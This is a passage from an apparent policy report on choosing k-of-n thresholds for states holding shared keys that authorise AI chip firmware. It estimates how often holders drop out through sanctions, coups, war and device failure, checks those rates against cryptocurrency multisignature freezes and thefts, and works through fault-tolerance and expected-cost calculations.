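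Sanctions are common enough to matter here. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) found that they affected about 12% of country pairs in 2023, up from around 4% before 1990. Five holders form ten pairs, so if each pair independently had a 12% chance of sanctions, there would be a 72% chance that at least one pair was affected. Sanctions are close to certain if the holders include great powers, because in 2023 the United States had sanctions on 113 countries, Russia on 53 and China on 47.

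Most of these measures would not stop a signature. About 80% of the affected pairs had no trade sanctions, only measures such as asset freezes and travel bans, and complete trade bans covered less than 0.1% of pairs. The states imposing sanctions are mostly large, while the targets are more widely spread. In 2023, 48 countries were under no sanctions. Large states can also be sanctioned, as Russia has been.

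The yearly chance that sanctions will stop a state from signing is partly guesswork. The latest release of the Global Sanctions Data Base contains 1,794 cases from 1950 to 2025, an average of 24 a year. If each case had one target and the cases were spread evenly over today's 195 or so states, each state would have a 12% chance a year of becoming the target of a new case. If one case in 20 prevented the target from signing, the yearly chance of that happening to a given state would be about 0.6%. Nobody has measured that fraction, but the holders could lower it by agreeing from the start that their laws will exempt everything needed for signing.

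If sanctions interrupt signing, the interruption may outlast several firmware versions. Felbermayr and colleagues calculate that sanctions from the 2010s that have ended lasted 2.7 years on average. Many sanctions are much shorter, but over 5% of those from the 1950s are still in force.

### Coups and rival governments

After a coup, the new rulers usually take over the ministry and the vault that holds its key, so the key is rarely destroyed. The other key holders then have to decide whether to work with the new rulers.

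*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other insiders to unseat the head of government, and a success as holding power for at least seven days. A later update lists 491 attempts and 245 successes in more than 12,000 country-years, or about a 4% chance of an attempt and a 2% chance of a successful coup per country each year.

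The result depends on how coups are defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois uses a broader definition and lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, almost twice as many as the updated list. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would substantially revise their data.

Geography matters far more. Europe had only 12 of the 457 attempts, and four of those succeeded. For about 35 European states over 61 years, that is a successful-coup rate of 0.2% per state per year. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, which is more than 3% per state per year across 54 states. The UN's development agency studied the successful and attempted coups of 2025 in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin (UNDP, 2026). None of the three is an obvious candidate to hold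 an AI chip key, but a group that wants members from every region, so that the world accepts its rules, may well include states with a recent history of coups. A single rate for all holders would then be misleading.

Coup attempts also happen in major powers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners held President Gorbachev at his holiday home for three days and cut his communications, including the link to his nuclear briefcase. Powell and Thyne classify this as a failed coup because it lasted less than a week. A key holder's three-day silence would rarely matter, but anyone who obtained the signing device during those days could use it.

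Sometimes a seizure of power leaves two governments claiming to represent the same state. After Myanmar's army took control in February 2021, the country's ambassador to the United Nations sided with the elected government and refused to give up his seat, so the generals named a replacement. The UN committee that checks diplomats' credentials put off a decision that December and again in later years. The ambassador therefore kept the seat, though he could not safely enter Myanmar's capital. In a longer dispute, the government that fled to Taiwan after the Communists won mainland China in 1949 kept China's UN seat until 1971.

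A committee can put off such a question for 22 years, but a chip accepts a signature from anyone who has the private key. If the army held the vault and the ambassador had a backup in New York, both could produce valid signatures. The FlexHEG check counts each holder's name only once, so the two copies would not give the state two votes. But the army could still sign one version of the firmware and the ambassador another.

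### War and the end of states

The Correlates of War project, a standard source in political science, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each, or about one new war every two years. With two belligerents per war and 195 states, a given state has about a 0.5% chance of entering a war each year. The chance is higher once coalitions are counted, since they bring more than two states into a war.

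Powerful states fight more often than this, but usually far from their own vaults. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without losing contact with its ministries. The collapse of the government itself is more dangerous for a key holder. Since 1900, this has happened about ten times among nine great powers: in China in 1912 and 1949, Russia in 1917 and 1991, Germany in 1918 and 1945, Austria-Hungary in 1918, France in 1940, Italy in 1943 and Japan in 1945. The other two powers, Britain and the United States, had no collapses. Ten collapses in roughly 1,030 country-years is a rate of 1% a year. After 1945, there were two in 640 country-years, or 0.3% a year.

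Historians could argue about several entries. Japan's civil service, for instance, kept working under occupation and might have preserved a key. The difference between the two rates matters more, because it depends on whether the long peace among great powers continues. Seven of the ten collapses came during or at the end of the two world wars, so even when the rate is low, there can be a small chance of losing several holders together.

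When a state breaks up, its successors have to settle who inherits its key share. The former Soviet republics settled who would inherit the Soviet Union's UN seat within days. On 21 December 1991, the leaders of eleven of them agreed to support Russia's claim. Three days later, President Yeltsin told the United Nations that Russia would continue the Soviet membership, including the permanent seat on the Security Council, and no state formally objected.

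Settling the Soviet Union's nuclear commitments took three years after it broke up. Its strategic weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the START I treaty had just set limits on them. The four states agreed in May 1992 to take on the treaty's obligations together, but it entered into force only in December 1994, after Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. Russia had an advantage throughout because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Similarly, a chip key kept in a single vault would probably go to whichever successor state held the building. Backups spread across the old country could leave several successors with a working copy.

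### Devices, codes and custodians

A stable and willing government can still accidentally lose its share. It would probably keep the key in a hardware security module or on smart cards. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that signs without releasing the key, and a smart card does the same on a small chip.

The French company Thales gives a mean time between failures of about 171,000 hours for its Luna network module. A year has 8,760 hours, so about 5% of such devices would fail each year. This is the maker's estimate, and it includes failures of parts that a technician can replace without touching the key. Hard drives provide a rough check because their failure rates come from actual use. The storage company Backblaze reported that about 1.6% of its drives failed in 2024. Makers of smart-card chips commonly promise that the memory will keep its data for at least ten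 years, but that doesn't account for lost cards.

With two modules, a holder should almost never lose its key to unrelated failures. If each module has a 5% chance of failing in a year and the holder replaces a broken one within a month, both will be out of action together about once in 2,400 years. The main danger is an event that affects both, such as a fire, a faulty software update or a mistake that staff repeat on each device. Reliability engineers often assume that 1% to 10% of failures hit every copy at once. A holder with backups would then have a 0.5% chance of losing its key each year if the share is 10%, or 0.1% if it is 2%.

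A forgotten code is one such common cause, because it can lock every backup that uses it. A smart card typically blocks itself after three wrong PINs. A second code can unlock it, but after too many wrong attempts at that code, many cards can only be erased. Nobody publishes how often government custodians forget codes. Private owners of cryptocurrency have lost many keys through poor backups, though a ministry with trained staff should do better. The cheapest protection is to require custodians to use every card regularly, so that they discover a forgotten code while another copy still works.

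A state can also lose the use of its share when the officials who know the code die or leave. In the United States, a man of 50 has roughly a 0.5% chance of dying within a year, and a man of 60 a little over 1%. If only one official knows the code, those are also the yearly chances that his death locks the share. Requiring two officials to act together doubles the risk. If any one of three can act, and the ministry quickly replaces an official who dies, the risk is close to zero, but a thief then needs to bribe or threaten only one of the three. Each state therefore faces a small version of the group's choice of k and n. Officials also retire, change jobs and lose the trust of new governments, all of which happen more often than deaths.

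### Yearly rates for planning

The table combines these figures into a yearly chance that one holder drops out. It counts an absence as temporary silence only if the absence lasts longer than the grace period, because shorter absences do no harm.

| Kind of disappearance | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | Device failures that hit every copy at once; the high figure is for a holder with no backup |
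| Temporary silence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | Collapses of great powers since 1945 for the middle figure; since 1900, plus sanctions, for the high one |
| Refusal or withdrawal | 0.2% | 1% | 7% | Treaty exits; American and Russian arms control; the US exits announced in January 2026 |
| Two claimants | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | Successful coups in Europe for the middle figure and worldwide for the high one |
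| **Total** | **0.5%** | **2%** | **about 16%** | |

If no missing holders returned or were replaced, 95% of the original holders would still be taking part after ten years at the low rate, 82% at the middle rate, and 17% at the high rate.

A rate of 2% a year is convenient for worked examples. It means each holder disappears once every 50 years on average, which fits a group of mostly stable states that look after their keys and sometimes quarrel. The rate is a rough estimate, because several of the entries rest on judgement. The low figures for silence and rival claims are guesses that a carefully chosen group would do better than the historical record. Some events are also counted twice, such as China's revolution in 1949, which was both the collapse of a great power and the start of a dispute over its seat.

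Two published statistics also happen to equal 2%, but neither supports the total. One is the share of country-years with a withdrawal from some organisation, which covers dozens of memberships at once. The other is the yearly rate of successful coups, which took place mostly in states that are unlikely to hold a key.

The total also counts every disappearance as permanent, although about half of the states that withdraw come back. So 2% is too high for a group that can wait several years for a holder to return, and too low for a group with a short grace period, which would also have to count many brief absences that the table leaves out.

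A group with a list of candidate states can improve its estimate by giving each state its own rate. A neutral state with good backups might be near 0.5%, and a state with a recent coup or a habit of leaving agreements might be well above 2%. Better hardware can remove at most half of the middle figure, because the other half comes from refusal.

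## Check the estimates against recorded key losses and thefts

The planning rate of 2% a year is based on the history of states and the reliability of devices. Shared keys already in use, most of which protect cryptocurrency, offer a separate check. Anyone who can sign for a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents, so companies with large sums often require signatures from k of n people. Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026) estimates that these multisignature wallets hold about $100 billion. Optimism develops software for Ethereum, a network that records payments and runs programs on a public ledger. Companies also use multisignature wallets to approve changes to their software, which is close to what the holders of chip keys would do.

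### Recorded freezes

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a learned society for cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its own election because one trustee, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his part of the key. The IACR votes with Helios, an online system that encrypts every ballot. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and reading the result took all three parts. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the announcement in which the IACR explained that it required all three so that no two trustees could collude to learn the result or the contents of individual votes.

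No money was at stake, but a month of votes for seven posts could not be counted, heise online's *WTF* reported. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association restarted the election with a 2-of-3 rule and a set procedure for managing keys. The election can now survive one lost key, but two colluding trustees can decrypt votes, which the association had set out to prevent. Commenters on the blog post by Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed this out, and one proposed 3-of-5. That would tolerate two lost keys and still stop two colluding trustees, but the association would have to find two more trustees.

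The IACR has used Helios for its yearly elections since 2010. If three trustees served each time, one trustee in 48 lost a key, or about 2%. With only one loss, the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 12%. The trustees were also individuals who needed their keys for weeks, while a state would have to keep a chip key for years. Still, 2% lies between the yearly rates of permanent loss estimated earlier, 0.5% for a state with backups and 5% for one without, so this case is no reason to change either estimate.

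Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held cryptocurrency for other firms, lost access to tens of millions of dollars. *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*, from the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, recounts the history. In March 2018, the company created several offline wallets, including one it called 98f. It started moving its cryptocurrency to another system in 2019 and believed it had finished by early 2020. In January 2021, it mistakenly gave customers 98f's addresses, and deposits began to arrive. That December, a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, and staff first discovered that they could not open the wallet.

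404 Media's *The Wallet Event* quotes a court filing that says Prime Core's signers needed handheld devices and that the company had engraved the backup codes on steel. By December 2021, the company could not produce what it needed to sign. It spent $76.4 million on ether to pay customers, and it filed for bankruptcy in August 2023 with $38.9 million still stuck in the wallet. Blockworks' *Prime Core fell victim to mismanagement, felt ‘ripple effect’ from crypto winter* reported that the wallet had multiple signers, but the court's history doesn't give the number of signers (n) or how many had to sign (k).

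The exact threshold probably made little difference, because one company managed all the shares and lost track of them all at once. A test signature before customers received the addresses would have shown whether the keys still worked. Holders of chip keys could make the same mistake with any share they use only every few years. In wallets with Optimism's liveness module, a designated backup owner can demand such a test.

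The largest of these freezes involved no lost keys. Parity Technologies supplied multisignature wallets for Ethereum, and 587 of them relied on one shared program for most of their functions. Parity had left this program without an owner, and in November 2017 a user took ownership of it and deleted it, apparently by accident. The wallets had various values of k and n, but none could pay out after that, even with every signature. They held about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Some owners wanted to change Ethereum to restore the program, but an advisory vote in April 2018 went against them, and the ether is still frozen.

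The Parity case therefore doesn't help estimate how often holders disappear, but it does show how the code that counts signatures can fail. Parity had released the shared program in July 2017 after thieves used a flaw in the previous one to take about $30 million, so a fix meant to prevent theft led to the freeze. If a chip's update check had a similar flaw, the holders could be unable to install a correction even with all n present.

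### Recorded captures

| Theft | Rule | Loss | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5-of-9 | About $620 million | The operator repaid users and raised k to eight |
| Harmony, June 2022 | 2-of-5 | About $100 million | The operator raised k to four |
| WazirX, July 2024 | 4-of-6 | About $235 million | The exchange stopped trading for 15 months |
| Radiant, October 2024 | 3-of-11 | About $50 million | The platform suspended its lending markets |
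| Bybit, February 2025 | Three signatures | About $1.5 billion | The exchange borrowed to cover the loss and kept paying customers |

The American authorities attribute all five thefts to North Korea. Groups with shared keys have therefore already had to defend them against a state.

Ronin and Harmony ran bridges, which lock up coins on one network and issue equivalent ones on another. The thieves broke into Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, and took four of the nine keys. They needed a fifth signature from a separate body, the Axie DAO. In November 2021, the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period. That arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, so the thieves could use it to get the fifth signature. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a customer could not withdraw money. Harmony kept its keys encrypted, but the thieves decrypted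 at least two, which was all they needed. An investor had publicly warned in April that the threshold was too low.

In the later thefts, the attackers tricked people with genuine keys into signing. WazirX, an Indian exchange, held five of its wallet's six keys, and the custody firm Liminal held the sixth. Three WazirX signers and Liminal approved a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. WazirX said Liminal's web page had shown its staff something different from what they signed, and each company blamed the other's systems.

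At Radiant, a lending platform, malware infected the computers of at least three developers after one of them received a file from someone posing as a former contractor. Their screens showed a routine transaction while their signing devices received a different one. The developers saw error messages, took them for ordinary glitches and signed again. Because Radiant needed only three of its 11 signers, it was well protected against a freeze, but the thieves had 11 people to target.

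Bybit used wallet software from a supplier called Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered Safe's web page so that it misled only Bybit. Three signers, including the chief executive, approved new code for the wallet that let the attackers empty it, because the page made the transaction look like a transfer between Bybit's own wallets. A higher threshold would have required more people to approve the transaction, but they would have seen the same altered page.

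Holders of chip keys would sign a hash of the firmware, and nobody can tell from a hash what the firmware does. A holder that copies the hash from someone else's screen is as exposed as Bybit was. To avoid this, each holder can compile the firmware from source code on its own computers and check that the result has the same hash. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file.

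### Whether the Binance theft involved shared keys

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The money came from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that these wallets pay out without human approval and that Binance's own systems signed the thieves' transactions. The public evidence does not suggest that the thieves collected shares of a key. Binance found no sign of a key leak, and the analysis firm TRM Labs saw valid signatures from Binance's wallets on one network after another (Heffernan, 2026, *Binance*).

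Binance says the operation began in June. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the attackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then took the money through a third engineer's. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that they also exploited a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Binance may have divided its hot-wallet keys among several machines, but that would not have prevented the theft, because its systems signed what the attackers wanted.

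The theft therefore doesn't show how high k should be, but it is relevant to how quickly holders should sign. Dalrymple's plan to issue new chip policies every ten minutes would leave officials little time to read each one, so states might automate their signatures. If k states connected their keys to systems that trusted the same source of policies, an attacker who controlled that source could obtain a valid authorisation without stealing any share.

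### A holder in police custody

The collapse of Multichain in 2023 is the closest match in this record to a state seizing a key holder. Multichain ran bridges between blockchains and used threshold signatures, with node operators in several countries. By the company's account, Chinese police took its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May and confiscated his computers, phones, hardware wallets and backup phrases. The servers for all the nodes ran under his personal cloud account, and the other operators lost access to them.

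In early July, someone moved more than $125 million from Multichain's wallets to addresses the company did not recognise. The company closed a week later. Its team had first suffered a freeze, when it could no longer operate its own system, and then apparently a capture, when someone else gained control. Nobody has publicly established who moved the money.

A seized share is more dangerous than a lost one. Suppose five states each hold one share of a chip key under a 3-of-5 rule, and a fire destroys one state's vault. The others still have four shares, and an attacker still needs three. If an invading army takes the vault intact instead, the others still have four shares, but the invader needs only two more. The group may not know whether the staff destroyed the share in time, so it has to plan for both cases.

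The comparison with Multichain is limited because police had to detain only one man, while a state's key would normally sit in a guarded building under the control of several officials. But if all the holders rent servers from the same cloud company, or send their officials to sign in the same city, one government might be able to reach several shares at once.

### Nominal and effective thresholds

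The nominal threshold is the k written into the rule. The effective threshold is the smallest number of separate people, organisations or systems that an attacker has to defeat to obtain k signatures. Ronin had a nominal threshold of five, but Sky Mavis had access to all five signatures the thieves needed, so the effective threshold was one. The effective threshold was also one at Bybit (a supplier's web page) and at Multichain (one man's cloud account).

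With n fixed, raising k lowers the risk of capture but raises the risk of a freeze. A shared supplier can increase both risks. Suppose the rule is 3-of-5 and three of the five states buy their signing devices from the same manufacturer. An attacker who finds a way into those devices can obtain three shares, enough to sign. A faulty update that erases the devices leaves only two shares, too few to sign, unless the states have backups.

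To prevent both, each supplier's devices should hold fewer than k shares and fewer shares than the blocking number. Under 3-of-5, each supplier can serve at most two holders. Under 4-of-5, the blocking number is two, so every holder needs a different supplier. Raising k from three to four therefore makes it harder to find enough independent suppliers, because few companies make high-security signing devices.

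Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, thieves took nearly $116 million in bitcoin from more than 5,200 addresses whose owners all used Coldcard, a brand of signing device. People who shared a wallet but all used that brand could have had less protection than their threshold suggested.

Elections provide more evidence, because officials have divided decryption keys among trustees for years. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira reviewed this practice in *REACTIVE* and found little real independence. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees and used devices with software already installed. The election administrator then kept the devices in safes that the administrator controlled. Each device needed a trustee's fingerprint, but copies of the keys were on thumb drives in the same safe. Someone who could open the safes might not have needed the trustees,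 whatever the nominal threshold was.

According to Benaloh and colleagues, if a volunteer trustee loses a key and nobody can count the votes, people will mostly blame the organiser and the technology supplier. Both therefore have a strong incentive to keep copies of everything. A chip manufacturer or a treaty secretariat would have the same incentive, because a freeze could stop its customers' or members' data centres. A secret set of spare keys would prevent the freeze but reduce the effective threshold to one.

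Backups made openly can also change the threshold. Benaloh and colleagues give the example of three trustees who sit around a table under a 3-of-3 rule, each with a separate key. If each gives a copy to the person on the left, any two of them hold all three keys, and the rule has become 2-of-3. This may be a sensible choice, but the group should make it knowingly. Two friendly states that store each other's backups make a similar change, because either state could sign for both.

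Switzerland's postal service takes more trouble over its equipment. Its online voting system divides four keys among machines with four different operating systems, so a flaw in one system should not expose them all. However, all the teams that run the machines appear to work under the postal service's authority, so a single order from its management could still reach all four. (The cantons that organise the elections have further keys of their own.)

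For chip keys, the hardest dependency to remove may be the holders' shared reliance on the manufacturer's expertise. Few people outside the manufacturer would understand the firmware well enough to notice a hidden change. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees often become "automata who just push the buttons they are told to". If the holders all rely on one company's assurance that new firmware is safe, their k signatures reflect only that company's judgement. A reproducible build proves that every holder has the same code, but each state still needs its own engineers to work out what the code does.

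### What the record leaves out

Thefts are much easier to find than freezes. When thieves empty a wallet, the public ledger shows the money leaving, and customers soon demand it back. When a wallet loses its quorum, the money stays put, just as it would if the owners were saving it. Optimism notes that stolen quorums make headlines, although losing too many keys can be just as catastrophic. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about freezes. Prime Trust did not tell regulators or customers about its locked wallet for months, according to 404 Media. The IACR had to announce its loss because its members were waiting for an election result.

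Some reported losses are also false. When the founder of the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX died in December 2018, the company said only he had known how to open its offline wallets. Its court-appointed monitor found that the wallets it could identify had been almost empty for months, and the Ontario Securities Commission later concluded that he had run a fraud. A chip-key holder would have different motives for falsely reporting a loss, but the other holders would find the report just as hard to check.

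Estimates of lost bitcoin give almost no evidence of how often k-of-n groups lose their quorum. In 2017, the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that between 2.8 and 3.8 million bitcoin were permanently lost, roughly 17% to 23% of those then in existence. It relied largely on how long coins had gone unmoved. Most of these losses probably involved single keys, and many dated from years when the coins were worth little and owners took little care of them.

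To turn any of these cases into a rate, a researcher would also need to know how many shared wallets are still intact. That number is rarely available, and many companies do not publish who their signers are or how they store their keys. The amounts stolen give a very rough rate instead. The five thefts in the table took about $2.5 billion between 2022 and 2025, or some $600 million a year, which is about 0.6% of the $100 billion in multisignature wallets.

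The true figure could be well above or below that. The table is not a complete list of thefts, and the $100 billion is an estimate from February 2026, so the total may have been different in earlier years. Bybit alone accounts for more than half of the stolen money. The calculation also gives the chance that a dollar is stolen, which differs from the chance that a group is captured because thieves look for the wallets with the most dollars. No similar calculation is possible for freezes, because nobody has a rough total of what they have locked up.

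### From companies to states

A thief who takes coins can spend or exchange them within hours. A single chip-key share is worth little, and even k shares can only be used to sign a file, which someone still has to deliver to the chips. Ordinary criminals would therefore have less reason to steal shares than coins. A government that wanted to remove limits from its own chips, or shut down a rival's, would have far more reason than they do to steal shares, and might spend years trying.

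It could also take its time. Thieves who obtain part of what they need to open a wallet have to hurry, because the owners may move the money to new keys at any time. Someone who copies one state's chip-key share can keep it until they obtain two more. With threshold signatures, the holders can prevent this by regularly refreshing their shares, which Benaloh and colleagues recommend for elections. Each refresh gives every holder a new share of the same key, and the old shares no longer work with the new ones.

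States can protect hardware better than most of the companies in this record. They have guarded buildings, staff with security clearance, and experience with nuclear weapon codes. They could also keep their signing devices permanently offline, which a cryptocurrency exchange cannot do with wallets that pay customers all day. Losses like that of Prime Trust, which forgot about a wallet and could no longer open it, should be less common in a ministry with regular inspections.

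But states face dangers that barely appear in the record. Most of the wallets belonged to one company or to partners with a common interest in paying customers, so their signers had little reason to withhold signatures as a bargaining tactic. None of the cases involved an invasion or a civil war. We therefore cannot use the record to test the estimates for refusal, withdrawal and rival governments, which together make up more than half of the 2% planning rate.

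The damage from lost or captured chip keys is also harder to repair. Bybit could borrow ether to replace what it had lost, and the IACR could ask its members to vote again. Chip key holders have no substitute for a missing signature. After a capture, they would need to replace the firmware on every affected chip, possibly while the attackers were still signing new versions.

None of the recorded cases justifies changing the 2% rate, but they limit where a planner can use it. The rate is the chance that one holder drops out. If five holders depend on the same supplier, a failure there can remove all five at once, however reliable each is separately.

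## Calculate k and n for independent losses

To choose k and n, a group has to use the 2% planning rate for one holder to calculate the chance of losing enough holders to cause a freeze. It also needs the chance that an attacker collects enough shares for a capture. Some limits on k and n follow from counting alone, whatever the rates are.

### Limits from counting

If the group wants to stay in control even after an attacker obtains c shares, the threshold k must be at least c + 1. If it also wants to be able to sign after losing l holders, k can be at most n − l, the number of holders left. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least c + l + 1. For example, a group that wants to withstand three captured shares and four lost holders needs at least eight holders. With exactly eight, it must use 4-of-8. With 11, it can choose any k from 4 to 7.

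The theft of a key's only copy counts as both a capture and a loss. To withstand t such thefts as well, k must be at least c + t + 1 and at most n − l − t, so n must be at least c + l + 2t + 1. Withstanding each theft therefore requires two extra holders, while withstanding a capture or a loss alone requires one.

A state has a veto if it holds at least n − k + 1 votes, the blocking number. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some states could have more votes than others in a k-of-n scheme. Under 8-of-11, a state with four votes could block any update, but if that state disappeared, the remaining seven votes would be too few to sign one. Giving a major state a veto therefore makes the whole scheme depend on that state's survival.

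### Holders who sign contradictory updates

Two quorums with no member in common need 2k different holders, so they are impossible if 2k is greater than n. With 11 holders, ruling them out requires a threshold of at least six.

A simple majority is not enough if some holders might sign two rival versions of the firmware, because two quorums under 6-of-11 may share only one member. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it might do anything, including telling its partners different things.

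Any two quorums share at least 2k − n holders. At least one of these must be honest, so 2k − n must be larger than the number of dishonest holders, f, which means k > (n + f)/2. If the same f holders might instead stay silent, the others must be able to sign without them, so k can be at most n − f. Both conditions hold only if n − f > (n + f)/2, which simplifies to n > 3f, so the group needs at least 3f + 1 holders. With 11 holders, f can be at most 3, and k must then be 8.

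A group may expect more silence than dishonesty, or the reverse. Other thresholds suit other mixtures:

| Rule | Silent holders it can survive | Double signers it can resist |
|---|---|---|
| 6-of-11 | 5 | 0 |
| 7-of-11 | 4 | 2 |
| 8-of-11 | 3 | 4 |
| 9-of-11 | 2 | 6 |

Each step up the threshold lets the group tolerate two more double signers but one fewer absence. Momose and Ren (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, found the same trade-off in networks of computers that must agree on a message. They set separate limits on the faults a network can have before it contradicts itself and before it stops. To keep working with l faulty members, and to avoid contradictions with s faulty members even when messages are badly delayed, a network needs more than 2l + s members. In every row of the table 2l + s is 10, so with 11 holders none of the four rules could tolerate more absences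 or more double signers without tolerating fewer of the other.

Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019), in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, add a type of participant called "alive but corrupt", which tries to cause contradictions but otherwise helps the system run. They reason that an attacker can profit from a contradiction, for example by spending the same money twice, but usually gains nothing from a halt. In one of their examples, a system with quorums of 70% and 80% at different steps withstands 20% of participants that might do anything, plus 30% that are alive but corrupt.

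Chip key holders could behave in either way. A state that wants looser rules might sign two versions but would not want its own chips to stop. A state bargaining for concessions might refuse to sign for months without ever cheating.

Malkhi and colleagues use two quorum sizes, an approach that also suits a scheme with one threshold, k, for signing new firmware and a lower one, e, for extending the old version. Any two groups that meet these thresholds share at least k + e − n holders. With n = 11, k = 8 and e = 6, they share at least three, so two dishonest holders could not secretly keep the old rules in force after the group had adopted new ones. The chips could keep running as long as any six holders remained, but changing the rules would take eight.

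### When holders can confer first

The group needs less overlap if its members can always reach each other within a known time. Each honest holder sends the others the draft it intends to sign, waits for twice the longest possible delivery time, and signs only if no rival draft has arrived. If two honest holders support rival drafts, either the second receives the first's draft before sending its own and should not sign, or the first receives the rival draft while still waiting, so at most one of them signs. Two contradictory updates therefore cannot both have an honest signer, and k only has to be larger than the number of dishonest holders.

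Under these conditions, 6-of-11 resists five double signers instead of none. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues) proves that this is the limit for recipients that only listen, as a chip would. Even when messages arrive promptly, the share of faulty members a system can withstand without contradicting itself and the share it can withstand without stopping must add up to less than 100%. For 6-of-11, each share is five elevenths.

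Such a wait is practical for routine updates but not for emergencies. The method also fails if communications are down for longer than the holders planned for. War is a likely cause of such an outage, and rival groups are also most likely to sign conflicting firmware during a war. A group that worries about this should choose 8-of-11 for its larger overlap, or put each signing key in a device that refuses to sign conflicting versions.

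Many designers of payment systems would lean towards the higher threshold anyway. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a halt may cost a business less than a reversed payment. The paper adds that people can end a halt fairly easily from outside by removing the faulty members, whereas a contradiction causes damage immediately.

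The second part of that argument does not apply to chips. Users of a blockchain can agree to install software that drops the missing members, but a frozen group of chip-key holders lacks the quorum to do the same. This is a reason to choose a lower k than those designers would.

### The chance of a freeze and of a capture

Counting alone leaves several possible thresholds, and choosing among them requires probabilities. Suppose each holder has the same chance s of still being able to sign at the end of some period, independently of the others. If each holder has a yearly chance r of permanent loss and nobody replaces lost holders, then s = (1 − r)ᵗ after t years. With a 2% yearly chance of loss, s after ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817.

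Under 2-of-3, a freeze means that no holder or only one is left. The chance that none is left is (1 − s)³, or 0.6%. The chance that exactly one is left is 3 × s × (1 − s)², or 8.2%, where the 3 is there because any of the three could be the survivor. The total is 8.8%. For any k and n, the formula is:

Chance of freeze = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) × sʲ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. Capture has a matching formula, in which a is the chance that the attacker obtains a given share during the period:

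Chance of capture = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Nobody has measured a for states. The next table assumes 10% over ten years, or about 1% a year, and assumes that a single attacker gets every stolen share and that the shares keep working after the theft. With 11 holders, the results after ten years are:

| Threshold k | Chance of freeze | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
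| 5 | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 7 | 3.6% | 0.002% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.0001% |
| 9 | 32.6% | less than 0.00001% |
| 10 | 62.5% | less than 0.00001% |
| 11 | 89.2% | less than 0.00001% |

Each holder has an 82% chance of lasting the decade, but an 11-of-11 scheme has only an 11% chance of still being able to sign at the end of it. The 8-of-11 rule, which guards against three silent or dishonest holders, has a one-in-eight chance of being unable to sign by then.

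The values in the freeze column depend heavily on the loss rate. For 6-of-11, doubling the rate from 2% to 4% a year raises the chance of a freeze from 0.7% to 12.5%. At the low planning rate of 0.5%, the chance is about one in 200,000, and at the high rate of 16%, a freeze is almost certain.

The risk also rises steeply over time. After five years at 2% a year, the chance for 6-of-11 is only 0.02%, so nearly all of the ten-year risk comes in the second half of the decade. The calculation leaves out yearly replacement, which would stop losses from building up.

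### Choose k by expected cost

The expected harm of a threshold is the chance of a freeze times the harm a freeze would do, plus the chance of a capture times the harm a capture would do. The best k minimizes this total. Only the ratio of the two harms, not their absolute sizes, affects which k is best, so the group can count the harm of a freeze as 1 and estimate how many times worse a capture would be.

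If a capture is ten times as bad, the expected harm in the example is 0.029 for k = 5, 0.010 for k = 6 and 0.036 for k = 7, so k = 6 is best. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the expected harm is 0.30 for k = 6, 0.058 for k = 7 and 0.13 for k = 8, so k = 7 is best.

There is a shortcut. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the outcome in two situations. If exactly k holders are left, they could have signed before and now can't. If the attacker has exactly k shares, it could have signed before and now can't. The increase is worth making if the cost ratio is greater than the chance of the first situation divided by the chance of the second, which simplifies to:

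(s/a)ᵏ × ((1 − s)/(1 − a))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In the example, raising k from 5 to 6 is worthwhile if a capture is at least 2.6 times as bad as a freeze. Raising it from 6 to 7 requires a ratio of about 103, and from 7 to 8 about 4,100. Each further step requires a ratio about 40 times the previous one, so the holders could disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a capture would be and their choices of k would still differ by at most one.

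The ratio also depends on what chips do when signatures stop. If a freeze does a hundredth as much harm when chips keep running as when they lock down, and a capture does the same harm either way, then letting them run raises the best k by one or two.

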